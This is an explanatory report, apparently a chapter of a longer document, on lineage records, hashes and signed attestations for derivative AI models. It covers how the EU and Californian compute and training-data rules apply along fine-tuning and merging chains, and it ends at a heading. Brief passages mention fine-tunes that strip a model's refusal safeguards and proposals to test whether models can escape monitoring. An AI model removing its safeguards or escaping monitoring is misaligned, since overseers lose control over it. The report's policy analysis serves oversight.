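# Provenance Records and Compute Attestation for Fine-Tuned and Derivative AI Models

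## Derivative models and the case for linked records

A lineage record is a machine-readable statement of which models and data an AI model came from and how its developer produced it. Such records matter because most publishers start with a model that somebody else has released (the base model, or parent) and train it further, compress it, blend it with others or use it as a teacher. The result is a derivative model, or child. Lawmakers have started to write rules that depend on a model's past. Some impose duties once a model's training has used more than a set amount of computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Others hold developers to account for their training data. Both kinds are awkward to apply to a child model, because its publisher may have supplied one per cent of the compute and a small part of the data, and may know little about the rest.

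Linked records are one proposed answer. Each publisher would issue a signed record for its own step that points to the parent's record, so an official or customer could trace any model back to its origins.

There are many such chains. Hugging Face, the main public hub for models, listed 3,265,679 models on 23 November 2026, according to *Spanner* (2026), a paper on measuring kinship between models. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analysed the hub's download history from June 2020 to August 2025 and found a new layer of intermediaries between the large laboratories and users, made up of organisations that compress, fine-tune and repackage other people's models. The share of downloads going to models with available training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. A publisher's name is also a poor guide to where a model came from. In *Models don't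 have passports*, Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026) sorted 46 models from NVIDIA's Nemotron family by their documented starting weights and found that 27 began from Alibaba's Qwen, nine from Meta's Llama and only ten from NVIDIA's own.

### How a child comes from a parent

A language model is a long chain of arithmetic with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. The *Glossary* from NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, defines weights as "numerical parameters within an AI model that helps determine the model's output", and includes weights from partway through training and those of fine-tuned models. In training, a developer feeds the model examples and repeatedly shifts each weight slightly in whichever direction reduces the error. This process uses nearly all the compute and produces a set of files containing the weights. Anyone who has the files can build on the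 training run without repeating it, which is why a child model can take so little compute to make.

Fine-tuning resumes training from the parent's weights, with a new and usually much smaller dataset. The developer may adjust all the weights or only some. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, from an industry coalition best known for provenance labels on images and video, treats a fine-tuned model as having two ingredients, the base model and the fine-tuning dataset. A lineage record for a fine-tuned model needs to identify at least those two.

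An adapter leaves the parent's weights alone and stores the changes separately. The most popular method is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). For example, if a table of weights W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers, the developer might train two thin tables, B with 4,096 rows and 16 columns and A with 16 rows and 4,096 columns. The model then computes with W + sBA, where s is a scaling constant. B and A hold 131,072 numbers, under 1% of W, and the developer can publish just those. A user can run the adapter beside the parent, or add sBA to W and save an ordinary-looking set of full weights. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning large models, covers both routes, including adapters that run beside a base in reduced precision.

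Quantisation reduces the precision of a model's weights. A tool rewrites each weight with fewer bits, for example four instead of sixteen, which shrinks a model with eight billion weights from about 16 gigabytes to about 4. This takes little or no data and very little compute. The model behaves much as before, although almost every byte of the weight files is different.

Merging combines the weights of two or more finished models. In the simplest form, each weight in the child is a weighted average of the parents' weights, αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂. The parents must be fine-tuned versions of the same base model, according to *Model Merging* (2026), whose experiments drew on 27 fine-tunes of the open-weight model Mistral-7B. Like quantisation, merging uses very little compute compared with training.

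In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Those outputs may be the probabilities the teacher gives to each possible next word, or just the text it writes. None of the teacher's weights are copied, and the student can have a different size and design. The developer never needs the teacher's files, because access through a paid service is enough. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) cites a case from February 2026 in which three AI laboratories opened more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and ran more than 16 million exchanges to extract the capabilities of a frontier model.

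### Which children count as derivatives

In 2026, the networking company Cisco published a *Model Provenance Constitution*, which treats two models as related if a causal chain of weight derivation connects them. Cisco accepts a link if a developer started training one model from the other's weights, distilled it from the other, transformed the other mechanically (by quantising, pruning, merging or converting the format) or made an exact copy. Any sequence of these steps also counts. Shared architecture, shared training data and similar benchmark scores do not establish a link.

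Cisco treats this as a relation between a pair of models, but a rule about derivatives must distinguish the parent from the child. A child model C is a derivative of a parent model P if someone produced C from P by fine-tuning, an adapter, quantisation, merging, distillation or plain copying, or by any series of these. The definition is easy to apply to a fine-tune but harder to apply to other cases.

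A definition based on weights does not easily cover distillation, because the student model may share no weights with its teacher. Cisco still includes distillation, as "indirect descent", but the boundary is hard to draw. Chang and colleagues explain that under the Constitution, formal distillation creates a link, while training on synthetic data from another model does not, if that is all the developer did. With language models the two can be nearly the same, so a developer who trains on a million answers sampled from a teacher could describe the result either way.

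Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which govern several of its open-weight models, define a derivative by its maker's purpose instead. A model is a derivative if its maker transferred patterns from Gemma's weights or outputs "in order to cause that model to perform similarly to Gemma". The terms expressly include training on synthetic text from Gemma, though the text itself is not a derivative. Longpre and colleagues, who credit a child model's downloads to its base model in some of their analyses, give fine-tuning and quantisation as examples of adaptation but leave the list open, so distillation could count or not. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* documentation gives publishers four relations to choose from (fine-tune, adapter, merge and quantised version), none of which naturally fits a distilled model. Purpose is hard to prove from outside and "formal" is hard to define, so a regulator who wanted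 distillation to count would probably have to write a new test.

NVIDIA built AceReason-Nemotron-7B from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek had made by training a Qwen model on text generated by its R1 model. Chang and colleagues class the NVIDIA model as a Qwen descendant based on its weights. R1 is by far the largest of these models, and whether its compute and data should be counted in the NVIDIA model's record depends on whether DeepSeek's training step is called fine-tuning or distillation.

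Merging raises a different problem. All of a merged model's parents count, Hugging Face lets a publisher list two or more of them, and these parents can share an ancestor. Suppose a base model took 10²⁵ FLOP to train, two developers each spent 10²³ FLOP fine-tuning it, and a third merged the results. Each parent's running total is 1.01 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and adding the two gives 2.02 × 10²⁵. The correct total is 1.02 × 10²⁵, because the base model was trained only once. This double count would be the normal case, since merging works on models with a common base. To prevent it, each record has to give the compute for its own step, not only a running total, and identify the model's parents precisely enough for a reader to find any shared ancestor.

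Cisco lists adapters among its nine mechanisms of derivation, and there is a strong practical case for including those published without their base model. Such a file contains none of the parent's weights, so one could argue that it is not a derivative. But C2PA points out that a LoRA adapter works only with the model it came from, so the user runs a pair of files from two publishers. C2PA allows the pair to be recorded either as one fine-tuned model with the base among its ingredients or as an ensemble of two models, though it has not yet written guidance on ensembles.

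The easiest case is a model that shares another's architecture but was trained from scratch. Open LLaMA has the same design and tokenizer (the table used to split text into units) as Meta's Llama-2, but its developers trained it independently, so Cisco treats the two as unrelated. Cisco also treats different sizes in the same family, such as Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B, as unrelated. Under this definition, two developers who separately train models on the same unlawful collection of books have unrelated models. Tracing the ancestry of one model won't lead to the other, so datasets need their own identifiers.

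Cisco also sets a standard of proof for linking two models. It accepts official documentation that names the parent and the method, direct verification of the files, or third-party analysis that is peer-reviewed or widely cited. When in doubt, it labels the pair independent, reasoning that a false link can lead to an accusation of breaching a licence, whereas other checks will catch a missed link. That seems right for a company that might accuse another, but a missed parent is the more serious error for a regulator adding up compute. Tests that infer ancestry from the weights will not always find that parent. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) reports that Cisco's own tool got 4 of 111 pairs wrong, including an extreme distillation.

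### Hashes, signatures and attestations

A hash is a short value that a computer calculates from a file and that in practice changes whenever the file changes. For example, the download page for Cisco's *Model Provenance Kit* lists a 64-character hash beginning 1454eddd beside a 738.5-kilobyte file. A user who downloads the file can run the same calculation, and if the two values match, the file is intact. Changing a single character in the file would produce a hash with no resemblance to the old one. The hash of a quantised model is likewise unrelated to the hash of its parent, so a hash carries no information about ancestry.

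A hash on a web page is little help if an attacker can edit both the page and the file. A digital signature ties the hash to an identity. The publisher uses a private key to compute a value from the hash. Anyone can check that value with the matching public key, but nobody else can feasibly produce it. Since a large model consists of many files, *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends signing a manifest that lists the files with a hash for each. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. A customer who gets one of those models from a third-party mirror can check that the files are the ones NVIDIA signed.

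An attestation is a signed statement about a file or a process. The Cisco download also has one, which gives the file's name and hash, the repository and exact revision of the source code, and the automated workflow that published the file. These details do not show whether the software works, and a signer can be mistaken or dishonest. CoSAI's remedy is for customers to decide which identities to trust and to stop trusting any that turn out to have signed a false claim.

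*Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses "attestation" differently, to mean a forensic test that compares two models to judge whether one is a fine-tune of the other. Unlike a signed record, this test needs no statement from the publisher.

### Six conditions

To link two records, a publisher puts the hash of the parent's record inside the child's signed statement. CoSAI ranks this "signature chaining" as the second of three maturity levels, above signing single models. Sharif's paper, an individual proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force that expired on 2 October 2026, specifies the fields. A quantisation record would hold the hash of the full-precision weights, the hash of the quantised file, the rounding error in each layer and the hash of the parent's attestation. If anyone later altered the parent's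 record, its hash would no longer match the one in the child's record. Sharif defines no record for a fine-tune by a second company or for a merge with several parents.

Even a complete format would be only part of what enforcement needs. For a rule about compute or data to reach a child model, six conditions must all hold:

1. Rule-makers have settled which derivatives count, and how to add up compute and data along a chain. The European Commission's one-third rule for people who modify a model is an attempt at part of this.
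2. Publishers actually produce records, with the fields the rule needs. Hugging Face's field for the base model is one that publishers fill in for themselves, and it holds a name and no compute figure. Software bills of materials, the component lists that some governments now expect from software suppliers, are the nearest precedent for how such a duty works out.
3. Each record points by hash to exact files and to the parent's record. A name will not do, because a publisher can change the files behind it. Hashes and signatures can meet this condition without outside help.
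4. The statements in the records are true. Sharif's format for training data includes a field in which the issuer declares that every document has a licence. The signature proves who made the declaration.
5. Somebody can detect a missing or false record. A developer who fine-tunes a model and presents it as original work can sign a record that passes every cryptographic check.
6. An authority with legal power checks the records and can act on what it finds, even after the weights are public. By then thousands of people may hold copies, and withdrawing the original does nothing to theirs.

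## Compute thresholds and derivative models

The European Union has gone further than most lawmakers in specifying how a compute threshold applies to derivative models. Its AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, roughly the company that develops the model and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The Act does not settle when someone who modifies another provider's model also becomes a provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain when this happens. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

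### Three lines in the EU rules

The lowest threshold is 10²³ FLOP. The Commission will normally regard a model as general-purpose if its training took more than that and it can produce text, speech, images from text or video from text. The Commission chose this figure after estimating that eight models with between 600 million and 3.8 billion weights took between 7.5 × 10²² and 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP to train. The threshold is only an indication. A model trained purely to transcribe speech does not count as general-purpose even if it took 10²⁴ FLOP, and an unusually versatile model can count despite being below the threshold. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, had identified at least 201 models above 10²³ FLOP and another 126 that might be, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

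The second threshold, 10²⁵ FLOP, is in the Act itself. Officials presume that a model above it poses "systemic risk", and the provider must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, which can be before training starts. The notification gives the compute to two significant figures and explains the estimate, which may be off by up to 30%. A provider can argue that its model is not among the most advanced despite the compute used, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

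The third threshold applies only to downstream modifiers, who become providers if their modification uses more than one-third of the compute used to train the original model.

These thresholds use two different counts of compute. For a model without systemic risk, training compute includes only the operations that directly contribute to updating the weights. To decide whether a model has systemic risk, the provider must count cumulative compute, which also includes work such as generating private synthetic data. A single "training compute" field would therefore be ambiguous, and a lineage record meant for EU use needs both figures.

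### When a modifier becomes a provider

The Commission considers that a modifier becomes a provider only if the modification causes "a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". It uses the one-third compute threshold merely as an indication that this has happened.

The threshold is a fraction of the original model's training compute because compute grows with model size. Training a typical large language model takes about 6 × P × D FLOP, where P is the number of weights and D the number of tokens (pieces of text) in training. A modifier who retrains the same model has the same P, so the fraction depends only on the number of tokens the modifier uses relative to the original training. For example, a model with 70 billion weights that took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP must have trained on about 7 trillion tokens. To pass one third, a modifier would have to train it on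 about 2.4 trillion more, which few do. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may meet the criterion at present and calls it "primarily forward-looking".

A modifier who exceeds the threshold has fairly light duties. The technical documentation need only describe the modification, and the copyright policy and training data summary need only cover the data the modifier added. If the original model had systemic risk, however, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too. The modifier must then notify the Commission and meet all the risk duties, because the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen the effects of such a large modification.

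To apply the test, a modifier needs to know the parent's compute, and the parent's provider may never have published it. If the modifier cannot be expected to know the figure and cannot estimate it, a substitute applies:

- If the original model has systemic risk, the line is a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Otherwise it is a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP.

Both substitute thresholds assume that the parent model only just reached its category, so they are nearly always stricter than a threshold based on the parent's actual training compute. A modifier of an ordinary general-purpose model who doesn't know that compute figure could face a threshold up to a hundred times lower.

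The EU's documentation duties may not give modifiers the parent model's training compute. The European Commission's question-and-answer page lists computational resources among the things a provider documents for the authorities. Its list for companies that build on the model covers intended tasks, architecture, number of parameters, formats and training data, but does not mention compute. Modifiers therefore have a selfish reason to want the parent's compute in a lineage record. They would also gain from an inflated figure, because it would raise the compute threshold that applies to them.

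None of this applies to the original model's provider. The Commission treats a model's life as starting with its large pre-training run, and counts everything the same provider does to it afterwards, including fine-tuning, quantising, merging and distilling, as part of the same model. If the provider of a model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP uses another 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP on further training, it still has one model, now at 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and must keep that model's documentation up to date. An outsider who used the same amount of compute to train the same weights further would become the provider of a modified model.

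Many customers fine-tune a model through the provider's paid service and never hold the weights, which makes it less clear who counts as the modifier. The Commission leaves such cases to individual assessment and suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor, so the provider could be the modifier.

### A worked example

Suppose company A trained a base model with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the systemic-risk threshold. Company B fine-tunes it with 5 × 10²³ FLOP. Company C, which has no connection with B, has 6 × 10²³ FLOP available.

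| Case | Compute of the modification | Line | Over the line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, knowing A's figure | 5 × 10²³ (17% of the base) | 10²⁴ | No |
| B, unable to find or estimate A's figure | 5 × 10²³ | 3.3 × 10²² | Yes, by a factor of 15 |
| C, starting from A's model | 6 × 10²³ (20%) | 10²⁴ | No |
| C, starting from B's model | 6 × 10²³ (17% of B's total) | 1.17 × 10²⁴ | No |
| One company doing all of B's and C's training as one modification | 1.1 × 10²⁴ (37%) | 10²⁴ | Yes |

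In one estimate, the Commission assumes that an NVIDIA H100 chip runs at half its peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second. At that speed, 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 560,000 chip-hours. The lower threshold of 3.3 × 10²² FLOP takes under 19,000, or 64 chips running for twelve days, so a moderately funded start-up could exceed it without noticing.

The last two rows show the main problem for lineage. In both, the final model contains 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training on top of A's work, equal to 37% of the base model's compute. If one company did all of that training, it is a provider. If B did part and C did the rest, neither is, because the one-third test applies to each modifier's own compute and the guidelines have no rule for adding modifiers' compute together. The guidelines also don't specify whether C's "original model" is A's or B's. The table uses B's, but C is below the one-third threshold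 either way.

A longer chain could go much further. If each modifier uses just under a third of the compute already in the model it receives, each step multiplies the total by almost 4/3. Starting from 3 × 10²⁴, four steps give about 9.5 × 10²⁴ and five give about 1.26 × 10²⁵, which passes the systemic-risk threshold even though no modifier exceeds a third. It is unlikely today that five firms in a row would use millions of chip-hours between them. It would also be an odd way to evade the rule, since the firms would have to build on one another's work while each gave up credit for the whole. But the test does not count the compute added across successive modifications. A cumulative test would be easy to write, for example by comparing all the training since the last provider's version with that version's compute. Officials could apply it only if every modifier in the chain, including those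 who owe no paperwork, had recorded the compute of its own step.

### What a child inherits in the count

The 10²⁵ threshold applies to cumulative compute. If a developer starts from existing weights or merges several sets, the compute that trained those weights counts toward the new model's total. The model that C made from B's therefore has a total of 4.1 × 10²⁴.

The two rules can give conflicting results. If a modifier adds 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to a base model trained with 8 × 10²⁴, the total is 1.05 × 10²⁵, so the model is presumed to pose systemic risk. But the modifier used only 31% of the original's compute, so under the compute criterion it is not a provider and has no duty to notify anyone. This can happen whenever the base model's compute is between 7.5 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP, because a modification using less than a third of that compute can then bring the total past 10²⁵. The Commission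 could resolve the conflict in two ways. It could depart from the one-third threshold, which is only indicative, or decide that a model that has just crossed 10²⁵ has changed significantly in its systemic risk. A modifier who read only the guidelines would not know this.

Merging leads to the same mismatch more easily, because a merge uses almost no compute and so never reaches a third. The double counting described earlier can also put a merged model over the threshold on paper. If two fine-tunes of a base model trained with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP each use another 5 × 10²³, their running totals add up to 1.3 × 10²⁵, but the true total is 7 × 10²⁴. The guidelines have no rule for shared ancestors, but counting a training run twice is hard to reconcile with a total of the compute "used to train the model".

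When a model is trained by distillation, the Commission lets the provider leave the compute that trained the parent model out of its total. The provider must still count the compute spent generating private synthetic data, including samples it later discarded. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, all 100 count. The compute behind publicly downloadable synthetic data does not count, since a developer may not be able to tell that data from other public text.

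Under the guidelines, a student trained from scratch with 10²⁴ FLOP, on private answers that took 10²³ FLOP to generate, has a total of 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP even if its teacher took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. That total is about a ninth of the systemic-risk threshold. The same rule settles the AceReason-Nemotron case, at least for compute. DeepSeek's intermediate model inherits Qwen's training compute through its starting weights, but not the compute that trained its teacher, R1. DeepSeek's step was both fine-tuning and distillation, and the guidelines treat each part separately, so it doesn't need to be classified as one or the other.

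A regulator could apply this rule using a record that identified the starting weights and private synthetic data. The rule's weakness is that a model can gain capability from another model's outputs as well as from its weights. A developer who copied much of a frontier model's ability through millions of exchanges would count none of the compute used to train that model. The Commission gives no reason for the exclusion, but it warns that the list may change as technology evolves.

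### The state laws in the US

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets its compute threshold ten times higher than the EU's. It defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained using computing power "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations", as quoted in the National Law Review. The total includes the first training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other "material modifications", according to the law firm Orrick's briefing *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Under that wording, a fine-tuned version of a frontier model is also a frontier model.

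A person who makes a derivative model may still have no duties under California's frontier AI law. The statute, as quoted on the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained or begun training a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use, at least as much computing power" as the frontier-model definition requires. The heaviest duties apply to a "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

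If a company uses 10²⁵ operations to fine-tune a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, its product is a frontier model. On a plain reading, though, the company is not a frontier developer, because it used only a tenth of the required compute. If the original model instead took 9 × 10²⁵ operations and the modifier adds 2 × 10²⁵, the derivative is a frontier model at 1.1 × 10²⁶, but neither company has used 10²⁶, so California has no frontier developer to hold responsible. California's rules therefore produce a mismatch between model and modifier, as the EU's do. In California the result looks deliberate, because the legislature wants the term "frontier developer" to cover developers "who are themselves at the frontier of artificial intelligence development".

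New York and Illinois have similar laws. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison from a Washington think tank, all three states have legislated on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. As passed by the legislature in June 2025, before later amendments, New York's RAISE Act covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distillation cost more than $5 million. The EU's compute count leaves out this case. The New York bill used a low money threshold instead of FLOP, so the teacher's compute mattered only for deciding whether the teacher was a frontier model. Applying such a rule requires knowing which model was the teacher, and a distilled model's files don't reveal that.

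For now, the American rules barely touch derivative models. The whole chain in the worked example comes to about 4% of California's line.

### Whether compute is a good trigger

A company can change what a model does with very little compute. For the 70-billion-weight model above, training on ten thousand examples of a thousand tokens each takes about 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than one part in 200,000 of what the one-third test requires. That can be enough to train a model to answer requests it used to refuse, which is a change in risk in the ordinary sense. Such a change would fall under the Commission's underlying principle but below its numerical threshold.

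There is also good evidence that later training can add general ability. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) gives Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before any later training. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability tests, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than o3 but a lower capability score, 137 against 149. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards success, accounts for much of the difference. These numbers don't show that the later training used little compute, so they don't directly refute a one-third threshold, but they do support counting that compute, as the EU and California do.

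A bigger problem for fixed thresholds is that the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that most Claude models released in 2026 took under 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that set new performance records. He attributed this to algorithmic progress. A Claude model below that figure is not a frontier model under California's definition, however capable it is, but it could still exceed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

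On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called the disclosure really bad news for international agreements that depend on verifying compute, and pointed to a clarification from Anthropic that the figure includes reinforcement learning. If smaller clusters can train dangerous models, inspectors who watch only large clusters will miss those models. Vladimir Nesov replied that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more. Nesov guesses that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that new methods stretch compute about threefold. On those guesses, a developer would still need about 10²⁶ operations today to match it, so whether a threshold is still useful depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. That is right as far as it goes, but it also implies that any fixed threshold has to come down every time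 methods improve. After a threefold gain, a threshold of 10²⁶ allows training that would have taken 3 × 10²⁶ operations under the old methods.

Defenders of compute thresholds claim less than critics sometimes assume. The Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" but uses it because it combines model size and the amount of data in one number that developers can estimate fairly easily. Developers also plan their compute before they train, so they can tell the authorities about a large model before it exists, which no capability test can do. With more than three million models on Hugging Face alone, regulators need a quick way to set most of them aside, and the EU's one-third test sets aside nearly every derivative. The Commission wants the threshold high so that most developers can build on existing models without heavy regulation.

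The case for a narrow filter depends on someone keeping it up to date. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* calls SB 53 a better first step than the bill the governor vetoed the year before, but says its value depends on California continuing to update the definition of "frontier". The Commission can change the 10²⁵ line by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. In California, the Department of Technology must send the legislature recommendations on the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. After Kaplan's disclosure, it would be surprising if those recommendations did not address 10²⁶.

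Several alternatives to compute thresholds have been proposed. In November 2026 an official report in California recommended baseline standards for all AI companies, with independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that laboratories set limits based partly on pretraining loss. For derivatives, loss would be a worse trigger than compute, because a derivative that gained all its new ability from reinforcement learning would have much the same loss as its parent. Anthropic would prefer to combine evaluations of the finished model with measures of whether it can escape monitoring and how far AI took part in developing it, and to have outside evaluators check the results.

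Evaluating the finished model is the only one of these approaches that catches a dangerous fine-tune made with little compute, whatever model it derives from. But evaluation is expensive, and someone has to decide which models to evaluate. Setting a low compute threshold and testing the models that exceed it seems better than using either method alone, though it would still miss a small fine-tune that removes a safeguard. To catch that, an official would have to look at who released the derivative model and what they trained it on, regardless of how much compute they used.

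### What the AI Office can do

The EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has had its main enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. It can demand information from providers, evaluate their models and require them to reduce risks or withdraw a model from the market. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The duties began on 2 August 2025, but providers whose models were already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

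The AI Office can ask A, the company at the top of the chain, for its compute estimate and the method and assumptions behind it. If A passed 10²⁵ without notifying the Commission, the Commission can designate the model on its own initiative and fine A. Companies that build on A's model can also lodge a formal complaint. Providers who have not signed an approved code of practice can expect more requests for information, and the Commission can count commitments under a code in a provider's favour when it sets a fine.

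The AI Office has less power over developers further down the chain. B decides for itself whether it crossed the one-third threshold. If B concludes that it did not, it has no documentation to keep as a provider, and the AI Office receives nothing showing that B's model exists. To check that conclusion, the Office would need A's compute figure, which it can obtain, and B's, which B may never have recorded. The same would be true of C and anyone who built on C.

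## Accountability for training data along a chain

Training data is harder to report along a chain of developers than compute, because each developer has to pass on a description rather than one number. If one company trains a model on a pirated library and another fine-tunes it on hospital leaflets, the finished model has learned from both, but the second company may not know about the library. The EU's AI Act and California's AB 2013 both require developers to publish information about their training data. They treat data inherited from an earlier model differently, and neither covers it fully.

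### What the two laws require

The EU AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training content. Open-source providers can be exempt from some of the Act's other documentation requirements but not from this one, according to the European Commission. The Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the required form. California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to generative AI systems released since January 2022, as the law firm Goodwin (2026) explains. It requires developers to post training data documentation covering twelve items on their websites.

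| Subject | EU template | California's AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Parent model | Name of any modified model already on the EU market, with a link to its summary if there is one | No item |
| Size | One of three ranges for each type of data | Number of data points, as a range or estimate |
| Public datasets | Name and link for each one above 3% of the public data of its type; general description of the rest | Sources or owners of all datasets |
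| Licensed and private data | Yes or no for commercial licences; names of other private datasets only if publicly known | Whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets |
| Scraped data | Crawlers, their behaviour and dates; the top 10% of domains by amount of content | No separate item |
| User data | Whether the provider trained on it, and from which services | Whether the data includes personal or aggregate consumer information |
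| Synthetic data | Names of the models that generated it, if on the market; some information about others | Whether the developer used synthetic data generation |
| Copyright | How the provider respected opt-outs | Whether the data includes material under copyright, trademark or patent |
| Other | Languages, latest collection date, removal of illegal content | Types of data, purpose, cleaning, collection period, date of first use |

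Neither law requires a list of individual works. The Commission says a "summary" cannot go that far, and the AI Office will not check work by work whether a provider used particular content. A novelist can therefore look up the main datasets and the biggest websites, but must rely on voluntary answers about the rest. Licensed data has the lightest disclosure requirements because the rights holders are parties to the deals and already know about them. The middle size range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, a factor of 10,000. *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, from the European advocacy group Open Future, criticises the template for accepting such wide ranges.

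In the EU, a modifier's training-data summary covers only the data the modifier added and must name the model it started from. This is sensible, because nobody has to vouch for data they never saw and a reader can trace the full history from one summary to the next. But this works only if every model in the chain has a summary. Most modifiers stay below the one-third threshold and don't owe one, and summaries for older models are not due until August 2027.

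*Bielik 11B v3* (Ociepa, Flis and colleagues, 2026) describes how SpeakLeash, a Polish open collaboration, built the model of that name by enlarging Mistral 7B v0.2 and training it further. SpeakLeash's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists six large public datasets, a licensed archive from an IT magazine and two models that generated synthetic data. It identifies the parent model only by name, as "Mistral 7B v0.2", with no link. It does not cover the data Mistral trained on, which SpeakLeash was entitled to leave out.

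Gaps can also occur within one company. Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Cyber-1-Flash* (2026), dated 27 July, names MAI-Code-1-Flash as the parent model and says that the parent is based on MAI-Thinking-1. Version 1.0 of Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) is dated 12 August, the day Microsoft placed that model on the EU market. MAI-Cyber-1-Flash was therefore on the market for sixteen days without a summary for the model at the root of its chain. Microsoft went beyond the template's requirements by naming MAI-Thinking-1 in the earlier summary.

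California's law covers many more modifiers. The statute, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, applies to anyone who "substantially modifies" a system for public use, including through any new version or update that materially changes it. Fine-tuning counts, and there is no compute threshold. *California Legislature Passes Generative AI Training Data Transparency Bill*, a briefing by the law firm Pillsbury, warns that any service provider that fine-tunes an existing model could be in scope. Companies B and C in the earlier worked example have no EU obligations as long as they know A's compute, but both would have to provide documentation in California if the public there could use their models.

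The statute does not make clear what B must write about A's data. It requires documentation of the data "used by the developer to train" the system, which suggests only B's own. But the twelve items describe datasets used in the system's development, and B's system would not exist without A's. Most fine-tuners will presumably choose the narrow reading, because the broad one would require them to describe data they have never seen. B could then post a page about its own fine-tuning set and never mention A, since no item covers the base model. A rule that combined California's reach with the EU's parent field would at least let readers trace each derivative model to its parent.

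AB 2013 may not survive in its present form. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, challenged it in court, arguing that the law compels speech and forces the company to reveal trade secrets. A federal court rejected the challenge in March 2026, and xAI is appealing (Orr, 2026, *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*).

### Naming, committing and proving

Tracing a model back to its parent is useful only if the developer's statement about the parent's training data is reliable. Such statements can vary widely in strength.

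The weakest way to account for training data is to name its sources. Two developers who both name Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, may have trained on quite different text, because each chose its own snapshots and filters.

A developer can also commit to exact data by publishing a hash. For a large corpus, the usual method is a hash tree. The developer hashes every document, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single value remains, called the root. Publishing the root doesn't reveal any of the documents, but the developer can't swap the data afterwards without changing the root. To show later that a document was in the corpus, the developer supplies the document and one neighbouring hash from each level of the tree. For 10 billion documents, that is 34 hashes, or about a kilobyte.

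Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* that tests on a finished model cannot reliably show whether it was trained on a particular record, and conclude that the trainer should commit to the training data in advance.

A hash tree has two weaknesses as evidence. It matches only exact bytes, so an author who hashes her publisher's file will find no match if the developer stripped out the page numbers. It also covers only the corpus the developer declared, so a developer could commit to a clean corpus and train on undeclared data as well.

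To rule that out, the developer would have to prove that the weights came from the declared data and nothing else. This takes evidence about the training run, such as the zero-knowledge proofs that Akgül and colleagues propose for fine-tuning. Their proofs cover the step from public starting weights to the fine-tuned model, so even a perfect proof of B's step would not cover the data already used to train A's weights.

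### One dataset through three generations

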